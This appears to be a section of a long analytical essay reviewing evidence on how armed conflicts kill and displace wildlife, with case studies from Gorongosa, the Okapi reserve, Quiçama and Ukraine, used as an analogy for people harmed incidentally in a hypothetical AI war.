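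No later review appears to have repeated the count of pathways. Rist, Norstrom and Queiroz (2024), in *Biodiversity, Peace and Conflict*, still describe some of the mechanisms as poorly explored. The most relevant recent study, *Armed conflict causes long-lasting environmental harms* (Krampe, Kreutz and Ide, 2025), looks beyond wildlife. As summarised by the Planetary Security Initiative, it used data from 2006 to 2020 to examine how war affects countries' environmental performance. It found direct damage, such as chemical contamination, and indirect damage through weaker governance, often lasting two or three decades after the fighting. This is consistent with Gaynor's account. However, it also found that more intense conflicts did more harm, whereas in African parks the number of people killed had no detectable effect on large mammals. Both results may be right, since shelling a refinery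 could ruin a country's environmental record without harming its large mammals.

The list of 24 pathways also omits species that armies introduce by accident, although rats did the worst single harm on Midway. *War-Induced Behavioral Change in Spotted Hyena (Crocuta crocuta) Populations in Tigray* describes another effect missing from the list. Hyenas in northern Ethiopia changed their diet and range during the war there, possibly because human bodies were available to eat, and attacks on livestock remained high after the war ended.

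### How pathways reinforce one another

The average study mentions 4.2 pathways, and one often makes another worse. *Resource Wars and Conflict Ivory* (Beyers, Hart and colleagues, 2011) traces how this happened at the Okapi Faunal Reserve, a forest reserve in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. There was little poaching in the years before 1996. Then soldiers and rebels moved in, looted the park headquarters and disarmed the guards. They brought in hunters and opened markets around the reserve for ivory and wild meat.

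With the guards disarmed, hunters had much less to fear, and they could sell what they killed at the markets. Elephant meat fed the armed forces in the region. Armed groups in eastern Congo used money from ivory to take over more natural resources, which gave them more to sell. In 2002, about 6.5 tonnes of ivory left the reserve and nearby areas within 12 months. That is roughly 950 elephants, at the average of 6.9 kilograms per elephant that Beyers and colleagues use. The reserve lost about half its elephants during the war. Afterwards, elephants were more numerous in the centre, where some patrols had continued.

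In the short commentary *Armed conflict*, Razum, Rickermann and Winkler (2026) argue that war generally works this way, harming people, animals and their surroundings together while weakening the institutions that would normally respond. They believe the combined damage is greater than the sum of the separate harms. They illustrate this claim but do not measure it, and not every combination of pathways makes things worse. For example, Gaynor and colleagues mention police in Serbia who stopped armed people from hunting, then hunted the animals themselves.

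A chain of effects can also reach animals that nobody was hunting at first. Daskin and Pringle describe how automatic weapons became widely available in Pakistan's Balochistan province during the Soviet–Afghan War, and wild goats and sheep declined sharply. Snow leopards had less to eat and turned to livestock. Herders then killed the leopards until none were left in the area.

### How much of the harm is collateral damage?

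Gaynor and colleagues grouped the pathways by the part of war or society they come from. Grouping them by why someone does the harm is more useful for a comparison with people. Of their 18 harmful pathways, 17 fit into three groups: incidental harm, exploitative harm and loss of protection. This is not their classification, and some of the pathways could reasonably go in a different group.

| Kind of harm | Pathways, with the number of studies mentioning each | Total mentions |
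|---|---|---|
| Incidental harm | Mines, bombs and chemicals kill wildlife (30); armies damage the environment as a tactic (23) | 53 |
| Exploitative harm | Displaced people harvest natural resources (42); demand for natural resources rises as farming and commerce decline (35); displaced people kill wildlife for food (34); extractive industries expand (33); guns become more available (29); new trade routes open (28); combatants eat wildlife (27); refugee camps put pressure on resources (27); wildlife products finance war (19); armies use protected areas as bases (16) | 290 |
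| Loss of protection | Enforcement weakens (67); conservation and research decline (44); traditional management weakens (34); international supporters withdraw (21); jobs in conservation and ecotourism decline (16) | 182 |
| None of the three | Combatants kill wildlife for political reasons (11) | 11 |

About 10 percent of the 536 mentions are of incidental harm, 54 percent are of exploitative harm and 34 percent are of loss of protection. The share of incidental harm would probably be higher if biologists had studied more birds, fish and insects.

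Exploitation and loss of protection often contribute to the same death, as when a poacher kills an elephant after the rangers have left. Much of the loss in these studies is therefore deliberate killing for food or money once protection has failed. Stray bombs and forgotten mines, which the term "collateral damage" suggests, account for only a small part of it.

### Is deliberate killing still indifferent harm?

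Deliberate hunting is a problem for using wildlife as a model of indifferent harm, in which harming the victim is not the aim. A man who tracks an elephant for two days and then shoots it intends to kill it.

One defence of the term is that the hunter wants the tusks, much as the soldiers on Wake Island wanted food. If he found a dead elephant with its tusks intact, he could take them and go home without killing one. Hunters' stated motives mostly fit this. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivations governing prey choice by hunters* reports that hunters at Quiçama killed large mammals mainly to sell the meat. They killed smaller ones to sell too, but often also to eat or to retaliate against animals that posed a threat.

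Retaliation looks more like hostility, and it is not rare. In *Illegal Hunting and Bushmeat Trade around Save Valley Conservancy*, a study of peacetime poaching in Zimbabwe, retaliation for losses to wildlife was a motive in 62 percent of responses, compared with 96 percent each for food and income. But even a herder who kills a leopard in anger might have left it alone if it had stopped eating his sheep.

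The political killings are harder to classify. Daskin and Pringle report that charcoal producers controlled by militias killed mountain gorillas to destabilise Virunga National Park. Their plan depended on the gorillas dying, but they presumably wanted the park's trees. They would have had no reason to kill the gorillas if nobody else had cared about them.

The argument against the term is that it groups harms that threaten different victims. A mine kills whatever steps on it, so an animal is safer if it lives far from the fighting. Distance helps less against hunters. Some at Quiçama were prepared to spend several days searching remote areas for large mammals, even after these had become scarce. Being unwanted keeps an animal fairly safe from hunters but does not protect it from mines.

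Many of the people who kill animals in wars are also not belligerents, and some may not be indifferent to the animals. A refugee might care a good deal about antelope and still kill one to feed a child. The definition of indifferent harm excludes that killing because the refugee gives the antelope's welfare some weight, though less than the child's hunger.

I think the term still fits most of the motives in these studies, but it is a poor guide to which bystanders are in danger. That depends a lot on whether they have something others want. The narrator of Wilczek's story says that humans had nothing a superintelligence would want. If that were true of people's land and power supplies as well as their bodies, the largest group of harms to wildlife would have no direct human equivalent. The refugee's case is less reassuring because it shows that a bystander can be killed by someone who would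 rather have spared it.

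## Animal counts before and after wars: Mozambique, Congo and Angola

A case study can explain how a war killed animals, but showing how many it killed requires population counts from before and after the war, preferably made in the same way. Few war zones have both. Researchers have come close in three African countries, using aerial surveys in Mozambique, elephant dung counts in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and hunters' memories in Angola.

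### The collapse at Gorongosa

Gorongosa National Park covers 3,674 square kilometres of central Mozambique, at the southern end of the Great Rift Valley. Around 1970 its grasslands held about as much wildlife per square kilometre as the Serengeti. Mozambique's civil war lasted from 1977 to 1992, and much of the fighting took place in and around the park. People hunted the animals heavily for food and sale, and ivory sales helped pay for the war.

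*War-induced collapse and asymmetric recovery of large-mammal populations in Gorongosa National Park* (Stalmans, Massad and colleagues, 2019) compiles aerial surveys from 1968 to 2018. Six were done before the war, and only three of those fully recorded where the animals were. The analysis uses these three and 12 postwar surveys.

The surveys' methods differed too much for their totals to be compared directly. Before the war, the ecologist Kenneth Tinley covered the whole valley floor from the air in strips a kilometre wide. The first post-war survey, in 1994, covered only about 4 percent of it, in strips 255 metres wide. Nearly every survey from 2000 used helicopters instead of aeroplanes, and from 2014 the strips lay edge to edge across one large block.

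To make the counts comparable, Stalmans and colleagues used only animals seen within the same 1,708 square kilometres of valley floor, and divided their number by the area searched there. The resulting densities can be compared even if crews searched different shares of the valley. Multiplying a species' density by its typical weight gives its biomass, the weight of living animals per square kilometre. Large animals count for more in biomass than in a headcount. One elephant weighs about as much as 19 waterbuck, a large antelope that lives near water.

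Before the war, nine species of large plant-eaters together averaged 9,298 kilograms per square kilometre. Across the surveys of 1994 and 1997, the average was 96 percent lower. Elephants, zebra and hippos had each declined by 93 to 97 percent. Buffalo had been the most numerous of the nine, but crews recorded none during a count until 2001, and no wildebeest until 2007. Pilots saw a few of both on other flights, so some had survived. National Geographic reports that surveys at the end of the war found 15 buffalo, six lions and 100 hippos.

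The last pre-war survey was in 1972, about 23 years before the middle of the period that the 1994 and 1997 surveys span. The average yearly growth factor (λ) over that time was therefore

λ = 0.04^(1/23) ≈ 0.87

This is a loss of roughly 13 percent a year. A loss of 3 percent a year would have left half the animals after the same time, rather than 4 percent.

The decline was probably uneven. The carcasses the 1994 crew saw were old, and the surveyors concluded that most of the losses of buffalo, elephants and hippos had happened before 1990. If the whole decline happened between 1977 and 1990, the animals' numbers fell by about 22 percent a year.

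Any single early count could be badly wrong. In 2000 the crew happened to fly over most of the park's elephants, which made their density look implausibly high. Two years later another crew searched much more ground and saw none. But two surveys are very unlikely to have missed more than nine-tenths of all the animals. The pre-war figures are also more likely to be too low than too high, because observers overlook more animals in wide strips. In South Africa's Kruger National Park, crews using a similar method missed about 15 percent of wildebeest and zebra and 40 percent of waterbuck. The true fall at Gorongosa may therefore have been slightly larger than 96 percent.

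### A recovery made up mostly of waterbuck

By 2010 the biomass of the nine species had passed half its pre-war level, and by 2018 it had reached about 95 percent. It grew by an average of about 15 percent a year from the mid-1990s, slightly faster than its average rate of decline.

The mix of species changed greatly, which the total does not show. Waterbuck made up about 4 percent of the biomass before the war and over 74 percent in 2018, when they numbered more than 55,000. Elephants, hippos and buffalo together fell from nearly nine-tenths of the biomass to less than a quarter. Zebra remained below 2 percent of their former density, with 13 in the main survey area and 44 in all, but sable antelope and hartebeest were more numerous than before the war.

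Most of the large carnivores had disappeared, and only lions persisted throughout. Camera traps recorded occasional hyenas and jackals. In March 2018 a camera photographed a male leopard, the first confirmed since the war.

Stalmans and colleagues suspect that waterbuck did so well because more of them survived the war. Waterbuck can live all year on the floodplain, which people cannot reach for many months. They can see hunters from far away there, and hunters have few trees to tie snares to. With few predators left, the waterbuck population then grew almost unchecked.

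The recovery was also confined to the best part of the park. In 2018 the main survey area had 8,880 kilograms of large plant-eaters per square kilometre. The figures from flights over the park's western and eastern edges in 2016 and 2018 were only 461 and 754. Snares were common there, which may be part of the reason.

Restoration work and ranger patrols contributed to the recovery. In 2004 the Carr Foundation, an American charity, began restoring the park with the Mozambican government. Rangers resumed patrols, and between 2015 and 2016 they confiscated 12,363 snares and 317 steel traps.

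The project also brought in 465 animals of seven species, mostly buffalo and wildebeest. This probably helped those two species, which had almost disappeared, but it explains little of the total. In 2018, nine species that nobody had reintroduced made up 98 percent of the large plant-eaters. Few animals wandered in either, so the new herds were mainly the offspring of survivors. In 2000, the crew flew 337 kilometres of survey lines north of the park and saw one sable antelope and no other member of the nine largest species.

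The project also provides aid to the roughly 200,000 people who live around the park. In 2025 its mobile health teams served more than 160,000 people, according to Lusa's *Mozambique* (2026). Daskin and Pringle say the aid is meant to reduce people's reliance on wild meat and increase their trust in the park. That is plausible, but aid and patrols expanded together, so we cannot tell from the counts how much each contributed.

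It is hard even to separate the effect of the project from the effect of peace. Stalmans and colleagues compared the waterbuck with a model of a population held back only by limited food and space. A simple version of such a model is

growth per year = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the number of animals, r is their fastest possible growth rate and K is the number that the land can support. Growth is nearly exponential when N is small and stops when N reaches K. The waterbuck followed the model closely from 1994, ten years before the project began. For this species, the end of the war may have been nearly enough. The early counts are too rough to settle it, and the slower recovery of other species suggests that they needed more help.

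The returning animals have also begun to restore the vegetation. Braga-Pereira and colleagues note that after the herds disappeared, tree cover grew by 51 to 134 percent in four of Gorongosa's five main habitats and an invasive shrub spread. Daskin and Pringle report that the returning herds have since eaten a major invasive plant back to its pre-war level.

In October 2024, surveyors counted 110,513 large animals, a record for the park, according to Gorongosa National Park (2025). That total includes 2,748 crocodiles and many species outside the original nine, so it does not update the 95 percent figure. Buffalo, hippo, impala and zebra had increased substantially, but common reedbuck, warthog and sable antelope had declined, perhaps because of more predators and competition for grass. The park released six leopards from 2020 through 2024 and 15 hyenas from 2022 through 2024.

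The 2024 count found 873 elephants, up from 620 in the previous count in 2022, according to the news site Club of Mozambique. That would be growth of 19 percent a year, far faster than elephants can breed, so the 2022 crew probably missed some or herds have since moved into the survey area. The park planned another count, covering 210,000 hectares, for October 2026, according to Executive Digest's *Parque moçambicano da Gorongosa prepara nova contagem aérea de fauna em outubro* (2026).

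### Counting elephants by their dung

War reached the Okapi Faunal Reserve in 1996, shortly after biologists had finished surveying its elephants. Forest elephants are hard to see among the trees, so the survey teams counted their dung. They cut straight paths, called transects, from 51 starting points across the reserve, then walked along them and measured how far each pile lay from the path. Walkers miss more of the piles that are farther away, and researchers can use the distances to estimate how many were missed. Between 2005 and 2007, teams that included some of the original observers walked the same transects again.

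Beyers and colleagues found that dung had declined by 48 percent, from 4.09 piles per hectare to 2.13. To turn piles into elephants, they needed to know how much dung an elephant produces and how long it lasts:

elephants per km² = piles per km² / (piles per elephant per day × days a pile lasts)

If an elephant produces 19.77 dung piles a day and each pile lasts 44 days, the pre-war density of 409 piles per square kilometre corresponds to 0.47 elephants per square kilometre, and the post-war density of 213 piles corresponds to 0.24. Over the whole reserve, the estimated number of elephants fell from 6,439 to 3,288.

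These totals depend on the two numbers in the denominator, and the first comes from elephants elsewhere. The percentage decline is more reliable, because errors in those numbers cancel out if the errors were the same in both surveys. But it is based on only 460 dung piles before the war and 286 after it. Although the decline is statistically significant, the true loss could have been much more or less than half.

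The ivory trade provides a rough check on the dung surveys' estimate of elephant losses. Seizures, market surveys and undercover reports indicate that at least 23 tonnes of ivory left the reserve and its surroundings during the conflict. Beyers and colleagues calculate that this would have come from about 3,400 elephants, close to the 3,151 estimated from the dung surveys. The agreement is partly luck, because some of the ivory came from outside the reserve, much of the killing went unreported, and calves born during the war would have replaced some of the dead.

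Informants in the trade said that rebel commanders and businessmen sent ivory from the region to Uganda and the Central African Republic. In 2000, military deserters set up large poaching camps in and around the reserve. The killing was worst between 2002 and 2004, when rival militias fought in areas with many elephants. Congo's national army then helped the park authority retake the reserve, and there was no recorded elephant poaching there in 2006. In 2009, soldiers from the same army led a new wave of poaching and reportedly killed 36 elephants.

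After the war, people's activities largely determined where elephants lived. A model based on human factors, such as the distance to deforested land, explained 17 percent of the variation in elephant dung between transects before the war, and a similar model explained 70 percent afterwards. Dung had clearly increased at nine sites, seven of them in the zone where rangers had kept up some patrols. Some of the elephants there had probably fled from more dangerous parts of the reserve.

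Beyers and colleagues also compiled elephant numbers for other protected areas in eastern Congo:

| Protected area | Before the war (1986–1996) | After the war (2003–2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Okapi | 6,439 | 3,288 |
| Garamba | 11,175 | 3,696 |
| Maiko | 6,000 | 1,000–3,000 |
| Kahuzi-Biega, lowland | 3,720 | no signs found |
| Kahuzi-Biega, upland | about 800 | about 20 |
| Virunga, savanna only | 469 | 300–350 |

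Some of these figures are unreliable. Those for Maiko are informed guesses, and biologists searched only part of lowland Kahuzi-Biega, while rebels were still there. Virunga's numbers probably held up because elephants arrived from a well-protected park across the border in Uganda.

Beyers and colleagues attribute the better survival at Okapi to its patrols, since Maiko and lowland Kahuzi-Biega had almost none. The patrols probably helped, but rangers can keep working only where armed groups let them. Rebels associated with the Rwandan genocide occupied lowland Kahuzi-Biega soon after the war began, and guards there were killed. Its elephants might have fared worse than Okapi's even if the two parks had started with equally good rangers.

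Elephant numbers were already falling before the war. Virunga's savanna had 2,900 elephants at some point before 1980, so it lost far more before the war than during it. Garamba had 22,670 before 1980 and had lost half of them by 1995, although by then refugees and rebels from Sudan's civil war had added to the hunting.

### Hunters' memories in Angola

Nobody regularly surveyed the mammals around Quiçama National Park during Angola's civil war, so Braga-Pereira and colleagues interviewed 115 people who had hunted them. The hunters were aged 20 to 80, and the researchers found them by asking each one to suggest others. Each hunter looked at photographs of the local mammals and rated how abundant each species was before, during and after the war, skipping any period when they had not been hunting. They used a picture scale from 0 (absent) to 4 (highly abundant). The researchers measured a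 species' decline by how much its rating dropped from before the war to after it.

The ratings fell during the war for 20 of the 26 species (77 percent) that hunters could judge with confidence. Braga-Pereira and colleagues at one point describe this as an overall population depletion of 77 percent, but the ratings cannot show what share of the animals was lost. A species whose rating fell from 4 to 2 did not necessarily lose half its animals.

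Large species declined most. Elephants dropped by two points in the savanna and one and a half in the forest, while the smallest species showed no change in abundance. Large animals provide more meat per bullet and breed more slowly. Daskin and Pringle found no significant effect of body size across Africa, but they studied only large herbivores. The animals at Quiçama ranged from elephants down to a 1.2-kilogram monkey, which made an effect of size easier to detect.

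Habitat also affected which species survived. In open savanna, hunters with automatic rifles could spot animals from a distance, chase them in vehicles and drive the carcasses to market. Elephants and red buffalo could retreat into the forest, but eland and roan antelope, which live in open country, could not. Over 90 percent of the hunters said that both antelopes had vanished from the area. The region once had about 8,000 red buffalo, but only small groups remain, in patches of forest in the south.

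Hunters' preferences changed as animals became scarcer. Early in the war they mainly pursued medium and large species, even scarce ones, because these were worth the effort. By the later years they had moved on to medium-sized animals in the savanna, but the forest still had enough large ones to pursue. When interviewed, they expected to be left with small game in future, such as rabbits and cane rats.

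After allowing for body size and habitat, Braga-Pereira and colleagues found no significant difference in decline between species that hunters named as targets and other species. They suggest that this is partly because people with plenty of ammunition also shot small animals that raided crops or killed livestock. Animals with no commercial value were therefore not completely safe, although most species under 12 kilograms were not targets and their numbers held steady.

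Memories are a weak substitute for counts. The interviews took place between 2014 and 2017, around 40 years after the war began, and people often remember the past as better than it was. Hunters who recommend one another for interviews may also have heard the same stories. But the hunters reported no decline in hares, and nostalgia alone would probably have made them remember more hares as well as more elephants.

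### Did the wars cause these losses?

None of these studies tracked a similar population that stayed at peace, so they had no comparison to show what might have happened without the war. Daskin and Pringle's African data are a rough substitute, since the average population in a peaceful protected area was stable. But any one park can differ from the average, and Virunga's elephants had already suffered heavy losses before the war.

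Gorongosa has the best evidence of the size of a loss but the worst evidence of its timing, because nobody surveyed the park between 1972 and 1994. That gap includes five years before the civil war and two after it. Stalmans and colleagues attribute the loss to both the war and the poverty that continued after it. Old carcasses suggest that most of the large animals died during the war and before the severe drought that struck southern Africa in 1991–92, and accounts of heavy hunting explain how they died. But nobody could tell from the counts alone whether a soldier shot an animal or a hungry villager snared it.

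The Okapi study provides the strongest evidence that people at war killed the animals. The surveys were only about 11 years apart, the teams used the same paths, and there are independent records of ivory leaving the area. More elephants remained near the ranger patrols, a pattern that disease is unlikely to explain. However, the study covers only one species, with one survey before the war and one after.

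Braga-Pereira and colleagues have the least precise figures but cover the widest range of animals, and the hunters could describe the war years directly. People with rifles should find large animals on open ground easiest to deplete. But a drought might also harm large savanna grazers, so this pattern would not be convincing without the hunters' accounts of what they shot.

These places may not be typical. Gorongosa is well studied partly because its wildlife collapsed so dramatically and a wealthy donor took an interest. Its losses show how bad a war can be for large animals, but not how bad wars are for them on average.

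### Survivors, and losses that could not be undone

Partial survival was common even in these severe cases. All nine large plant-eating species in the Gorongosa study survived the war, although some nearly disappeared. About half of Okapi's elephants remained, and hunters at Quiçama still found signs of elephants and buffalo. Elsewhere in Angola, observers saw more than 200 giant sable antelopes in one area of Cangandala National Park in 2026, compared with around 200 in the whole country in 2019, according to Xinhua's *Angola's Cangandala National Park sees record 200-plus giant sable antelopes* (2026).

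Some animals survived partly because hunting becomes less worthwhile as animals get scarce, as it did in the savanna at Quiçama. Some also hid in swamps and thick forest. Scarcity protects animals less when their horns or tusks are valuable enough to justify a long search.

The northern white rhino is the clearest case of a population that could not recover. The last wild population, in Garamba, disappeared during Congo's wars. By 2022 only two of the rhinos were left, Najin and Fatu, both in captivity in Kenya, according to Daskin and Pringle. Both are female, so they cannot restore the population by ordinary breeding.

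Garamba's elephants lost about two-thirds of their number in the same wars, but thousands remained. The same proportional loss would have cut a group of 30 rhinos to ten, few enough for one gang of poachers to kill. The rhinos were so vulnerable because their other wild populations had already gone. War then destroyed the last one, as it had destroyed the last population of Laysan rails on Midway.

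Predators are also easy to lose completely because there are few of them. Daskin and Pringle note that 1,000 kilograms of prey generally support only about 15 kilograms of carnivore. Gorongosa's missing predators still lived in other parts of Africa, so the park could bring some back. Replacements are harder to find for the kouprey, a critically endangered wild ox. It disappeared from eastern Cambodia during decades of conflict, as did the region's elephants and Siamese crocodiles.

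A population that recovers in number may still differ from the one before the war. Ivory hunters at Gorongosa had no reason to shoot elephants without tusks, and tusklessness became more common among the survivors and their descendants.

### Who brought the animals back

Peace alone did not reliably bring large animals back. At Quiçama, the government confiscated most of the automatic weapons after 2002, but the large species had not recovered when Braga-Pereira and colleagues finished their interviews in 2017, and people were still hunting there. A relocation project brought animals to a special area of the park, but many belonged to non-native species. Three monkey species did recover from their wartime declines, without any special programme.

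Mozambique's elephants were also in trouble long after the civil war. In the 2018 national census, 48 percent of the elephants that surveyors recorded were dead, a sign of heavy recent poaching. BIOFUND's *Mozambique Estimates 22,718 Elephants and Records Signs of Wildlife Recovery* (2026) reports that by 2025 this share had fallen to 4.6 percent and the estimated population had risen from 9,114 to 22,718. That growth of about 14 percent a year is too fast for breeding alone, and BIOFUND says that elephants moving between Mozambique, South Africa and Zimbabwe contributed. The head of the country's conservation agency credits stronger law enforcement and cooperation across borders.

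Where large animals recovered well, or at least survived better, outsiders had usually paid for their protection. An American philanthropist's foundation helped run Gorongosa. Foreign conservation groups and UNESCO supported the Okapi patrols during the worst of the killing. The wild goats and sheep of Pakistan's Balochistan province recovered with help from the US Fish and Wildlife Service. Regulated trophy hunting there brought in money, and local people worked as game rangers. Beyers and colleagues mention a similar pattern in Rwanda, where parks supported by international charities were damaged far less during the 1994 genocide than those without such support.

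Donors may prefer places where success looks likely, so these cases probably make their money look more effective than it was. The waterbuck at Gorongosa show that a fast-breeding species with enough survivors may need little help. Help mattered more for buffalo, wildebeest and leopards, which had few survivors or none.

The people who helped these animals were the same species as the soldiers who had killed them, and they wanted the animals to live. People caught in a war between AI systems might have no benefactor as powerful. They would also need one less, because people can grow their own food, treat their own sick and organise their own defence if the fighting leaves them the means.

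## Records made during and after the fighting: satellites, cameras and field surveys

Surveys from before and after a war miss the years between, a gap of 22 years at Gorongosa. A few kinds of record do cover the fighting. Satellites kept photographing Congo's forests while biologists stayed away, and automatic cameras kept running at Chernobyl when the Russian army occupied it. But most of these records measure something other than the number of animals, such as tree cover or how often deer walk past a camera.

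### Forest loss in satellite images

Daskin and Pringle report a comparison in which tropical forest disappeared two to four times as fast in conflict areas as in peaceful ones. The comparison did not control for population density or ease of access. Both matter, because wars tend to happen where there are people, and people clear forest there in peacetime too. *The impacts of warfare and armed conflict on land systems*, which combines a map of conflicts with a literature review, found that war changes land use mainly in densely populated areas.

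An invented example shows how misleading the comparison could be. Suppose that forest near roads disappears at 1 percent a year and remote forest at 0.1 percent, with or without a war. If 80 percent of the forest in conflict areas is near roads, but only 20 percent of the forest in peaceful areas is, the average rates are

conflict areas: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 percent a year

peaceful areas: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 percent a year

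Forest in conflict areas would disappear almost three times as fast even if war had no effect. The real imbalance may be much smaller, but without the controls we can't tell how much of the difference is due to war.

Landholm, Pradhan and Kropp (2019) stress in *Diverging Forest Land Use Dynamics Induced by Armed Conflict across the Tropics* that conflict can cause forest clearing in one region and regrowth in another, even within a single country. Clearing can also increase after a conflict, as it did in Colombia's protected areas, according to *Deforestation in Colombian protected areas increased during post-conflict periods*.

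*Impacts of civil conflict on primary forest habitat* (Nackoney, Molinario and colleagues, 2014) covers the area around two reserves in the northern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Old forest there disappeared about twice as fast in the 1990s as in the 2000s. Many of the new clearings were small and isolated, which, according to Smithsonian Magazine, suggests that villagers moved into the forest when fighting broke out. The magazine also reports that the rate of loss fell after the second civil war ended.

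The decades do not match the wars, which lasted from 1996 to 1997 and from 1998 to 2003, so the figures do not establish that displaced people cleared forest at twice the peacetime rate. The 1990s include about six years before the first war, and the 2000s include about three years of the second. Without cloud-free images from 1995, the researchers could not separate the early 1990s from the war years. If war was the cause, mixing violent and peaceful years probably made its effect look smaller than it was. But something else in the early 1990s could also explain part of the difference.

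Total forest loss was small, usually under 1 percent between one satellite image and the next. But Mongabay's *Even minor forest disturbance can cause great ape population crashes* (2016) reports that a few new clearings and more hunting were enough to make bonobos, apes that live only in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, decline or disappear. A researcher with only the satellite images would have concluded that the war did little harm.

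Displaced people also need wood. *Gorillas in the midst* uses a model to estimate that supporting officially recorded refugees in sub-Saharan Africa took about 35,000 hectares of timber between 1990 and 2005, less than a tenth of the area of Gorongosa National Park. If the model is about right, the regional total is modest, though the land around a large camp may end up bare.

Sometimes armed groups have reasons both to destroy a forest and to protect it. Tree loss has risen sharply in Virunga and Kahuzi-Biega national parks since the rebel group M23 resumed fighting in late 2021, according to Mongabay's *The environmental toll of the M23 conflict in eastern DRC* (2025). Both rebels and government forces have profited by taxing illegal charcoal and timber from the parks. But M23 also has a reason to support conservation, because it wants to look like a competent government.

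### When armies destroy habitat on purpose

American forces sprayed more than 70 million litres of herbicide in Vietnam between 1962 and 1971, mainly to strip the leaves from forests that hid enemy fighters, but also to kill crops. The spraying covered about a third of southern Vietnam's mangroves, the trees that grow along muddy tropical coasts, and a single dose could kill them. *Understanding systemic land use dynamics in conflict-affected territories* lists Vietnam and Mozambique as countries with massive deforestation during conflict, and Sierra Leone as one where forests benefited.

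The air force sprayed herbicide to destroy the trees, and the harm to the animals living among them was incidental. The volume of herbicide is fairly well known because the air force kept records of its flights, but there were few animal counts to compare with it.

Iraqi forces retreating from Kuwait in 1991 set fire to more than 600 oil wells, and crews put out the last one in November. Iraqi forces had also released oil into the Persian Gulf, with estimates ranging from about 4 million to 11 million barrels. The oil coated hundreds of kilometres of the Saudi coast and killed perhaps 30,000 seabirds. People could count the burning wells, but the figures for oil and birds are much rougher.

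The wells burned because they were valuable to Kuwait, and seabirds living nearby suffered. Animals can be harmed this way even when neither side wants anything from them, if one side wrecks a place to keep it from the other.

### Ukraine at the end of 2026

The full-scale war in Ukraine is in its fifth year, and forest loss is among the few kinds of damage to nature there that researchers have measured. *Impact of the war on forest ecosystem in Ukraine* compares satellite images of four regions, which lost 16,261 hectares of forest in 2021 and 35,400 in 2022, the year of the invasion. The 2022 loss is about equal to the 15-year total in the model of African refugees' wood use.

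The area of burnt forest nearly tripled, from 4,307 to 12,206 hectares, but fire explains only about 41 percent of the increase. The rest was woodland that became open ground without burning, which could include both logging and felling by troops. Fire's share of the loss varied a lot by region. It was more than half in the Kyiv region but only 12 percent in Zhytomyr.

This comparison is better than one between different places, because roads and villages hardly change in a year. But it covers only one year on each side, and forest fires also depend on the weather.

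The main figure for protected land comes from Ukraine's State Environmental Inspectorate, which estimates that protected areas account for more than half of all confirmed environmental damage in government-held territory, according to the Ukrainian Nature Conservation Group's *Protected Areas Network of Ukraine* (2026). This is a share of confirmed damage, so it doesn't show how much of the country's protected land the war has damaged. It also leaves out occupied territory, and inspectors may have documented damage more carefully in nature reserves than elsewhere.

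Gazete Oksijen's *Savaşın görünmeyen yüzü* (2026), a Turkish version of a New York Times report from November, says that millions of farm animals have died in Ukraine but that it is impossible to determine how many wild animals have. It describes thousands of kilometres of netting that soldiers put up over roads in the Donbas to stop drones. Birds, deer and foxes often get caught in the netting, or in the hair-thin fibre-optic cables used to control some drones, and rescuers free only a few. *This Anti-Drone Tech Has An Unintentional Impact On Local Wildlife* (Greenbaum, 2026) also describes nets catching birds.

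Omni's *I bilder* (2026), a Swedish presentation of the same New York Times report, begins with a moose calf on an operating table near Chernobyl, its hooves badly burnt. The calf had fled a forest fire caused by the war. Such cases show that animals are suffering and in what ways, but they can't show how many.

Some animals have used what the war left behind. Near the front, researchers found a small nest that a bird had woven from grass and fibre-optic cable, according to Reuters' *Bird nests of fibre-optic cables show war's impact on Ukraine* (2026). In a steppe park between Mykolaiv and Kherson, where the front line ran in 2022, foxes have dug burrows in shell craters.

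The plants in that park have done less well. Botanists there spend about two hours at each crater, recording what grows in and around it. The UWEC Work Group's *Environmental consequences of the war in Ukraine. September–October 26* (2026) reports that explosions destroy the plant cover and alter the soil, and that invasive weeds such as ragweed then move in. The same happens along military vehicle tracks. Several species of feather grass can grow together on undisturbed steppe, but uniform weeds cover most of the churned ground.

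Part of the park is still mined, and the scientists who went there in 2025 wore body armour and carried tourniquets. Even where researchers can work, they tend to overlook some kinds of life. Beddoe, Ross and colleagues (2026) note in *The Missing Layer of Environmental Peacebuilding* that assessments after wars usually measure soil chemistry and ignore the organisms living in the soil.

The largest change to habitat came in June 2023, when the Kakhovka dam on the Dnipro river collapsed. *Dogs of War* (Martsiv, Dykyy and colleagues, 2025) calls its destruction an intentional environmental disaster. The dam's reservoir had covered more than 2,000 square kilometres. Its water flooded the land downstream, and fish died as the reservoir emptied. Young willows have since spread over much of the exposed bed. The change was a disaster for animals that needed the reservoir, but it may help those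 that can live in a young floodplain forest.

A zoologist interviewed for EcoPolitic's *It's not just war and poachers* says large animals, including eagles and storks, fled the front in the first year of the full-scale war, leaving mostly small animals that can hide in burrows. Away from the front, Ukraine banned hunting, and the zoologist says many species, including moose, have increased as a result. This is one expert's account, but it is plausible because the Ukrainian state kept enough control to forbid hunting, whereas war in Angola and Congo put more guns in hunters' hands.

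### Camera traps during the occupation of Chernobyl

The most detailed record of wild animals during combat comes from the Chernobyl Exclusion Zone, 2,600 square kilometres around the nuclear plant that exploded in 1986. After people left, lynx and brown bears returned, and moose, deer and wolves multiplied. To study the lynx, the ecologist Svitlana Kudrenko and her colleagues had set up camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes an infrared sensor.

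Russian forces entered the zone on 24 February 2022 and stayed for about five weeks, using it as a route towards Kyiv. After they withdrew, Ukrainian soldiers cleared mines so that the researchers could recover data from 31 cameras. According to the University of Freiburg's *Wildlife in Chornobyl is changing its behaviour during Russian invasion* (2026), the cameras ran from 19 January to 6 May, covering the periods before, during and after the occupation. For comparison, the team had pictures taken between 19 January and 21 March 2021 by the same 31 cameras and 25 others.

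The journal *Science* published the results as *Changes in wildlife activity patterns in response to war in Ukraine* (2026). Kudrenko and her colleagues counted how often the cameras detected each of 11 species by day and by night. To build a daily index of the conflict's intensity, they interviewed people who had been there, including employees of the nuclear plant, and rated events such as convoys, shelling and air strikes from zero to ten. They allowed for rain, nearby roads and places where people were always present, and used NASA satellite data to identify days with fires or explosions.

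They expected animals to become more nocturnal, as animals often do to avoid people. Some species did respond in the expected way, but others did not:

| Species | Response |
|---|---|
| Red deer | Less active at night than in the same period of 2021; more detections overall as conflict intensified; more active at night on days with fires |
| Red fox | Less active at night than in 2021; more detections near places with people |
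| Roe deer | Fewer detections as conflict intensified |
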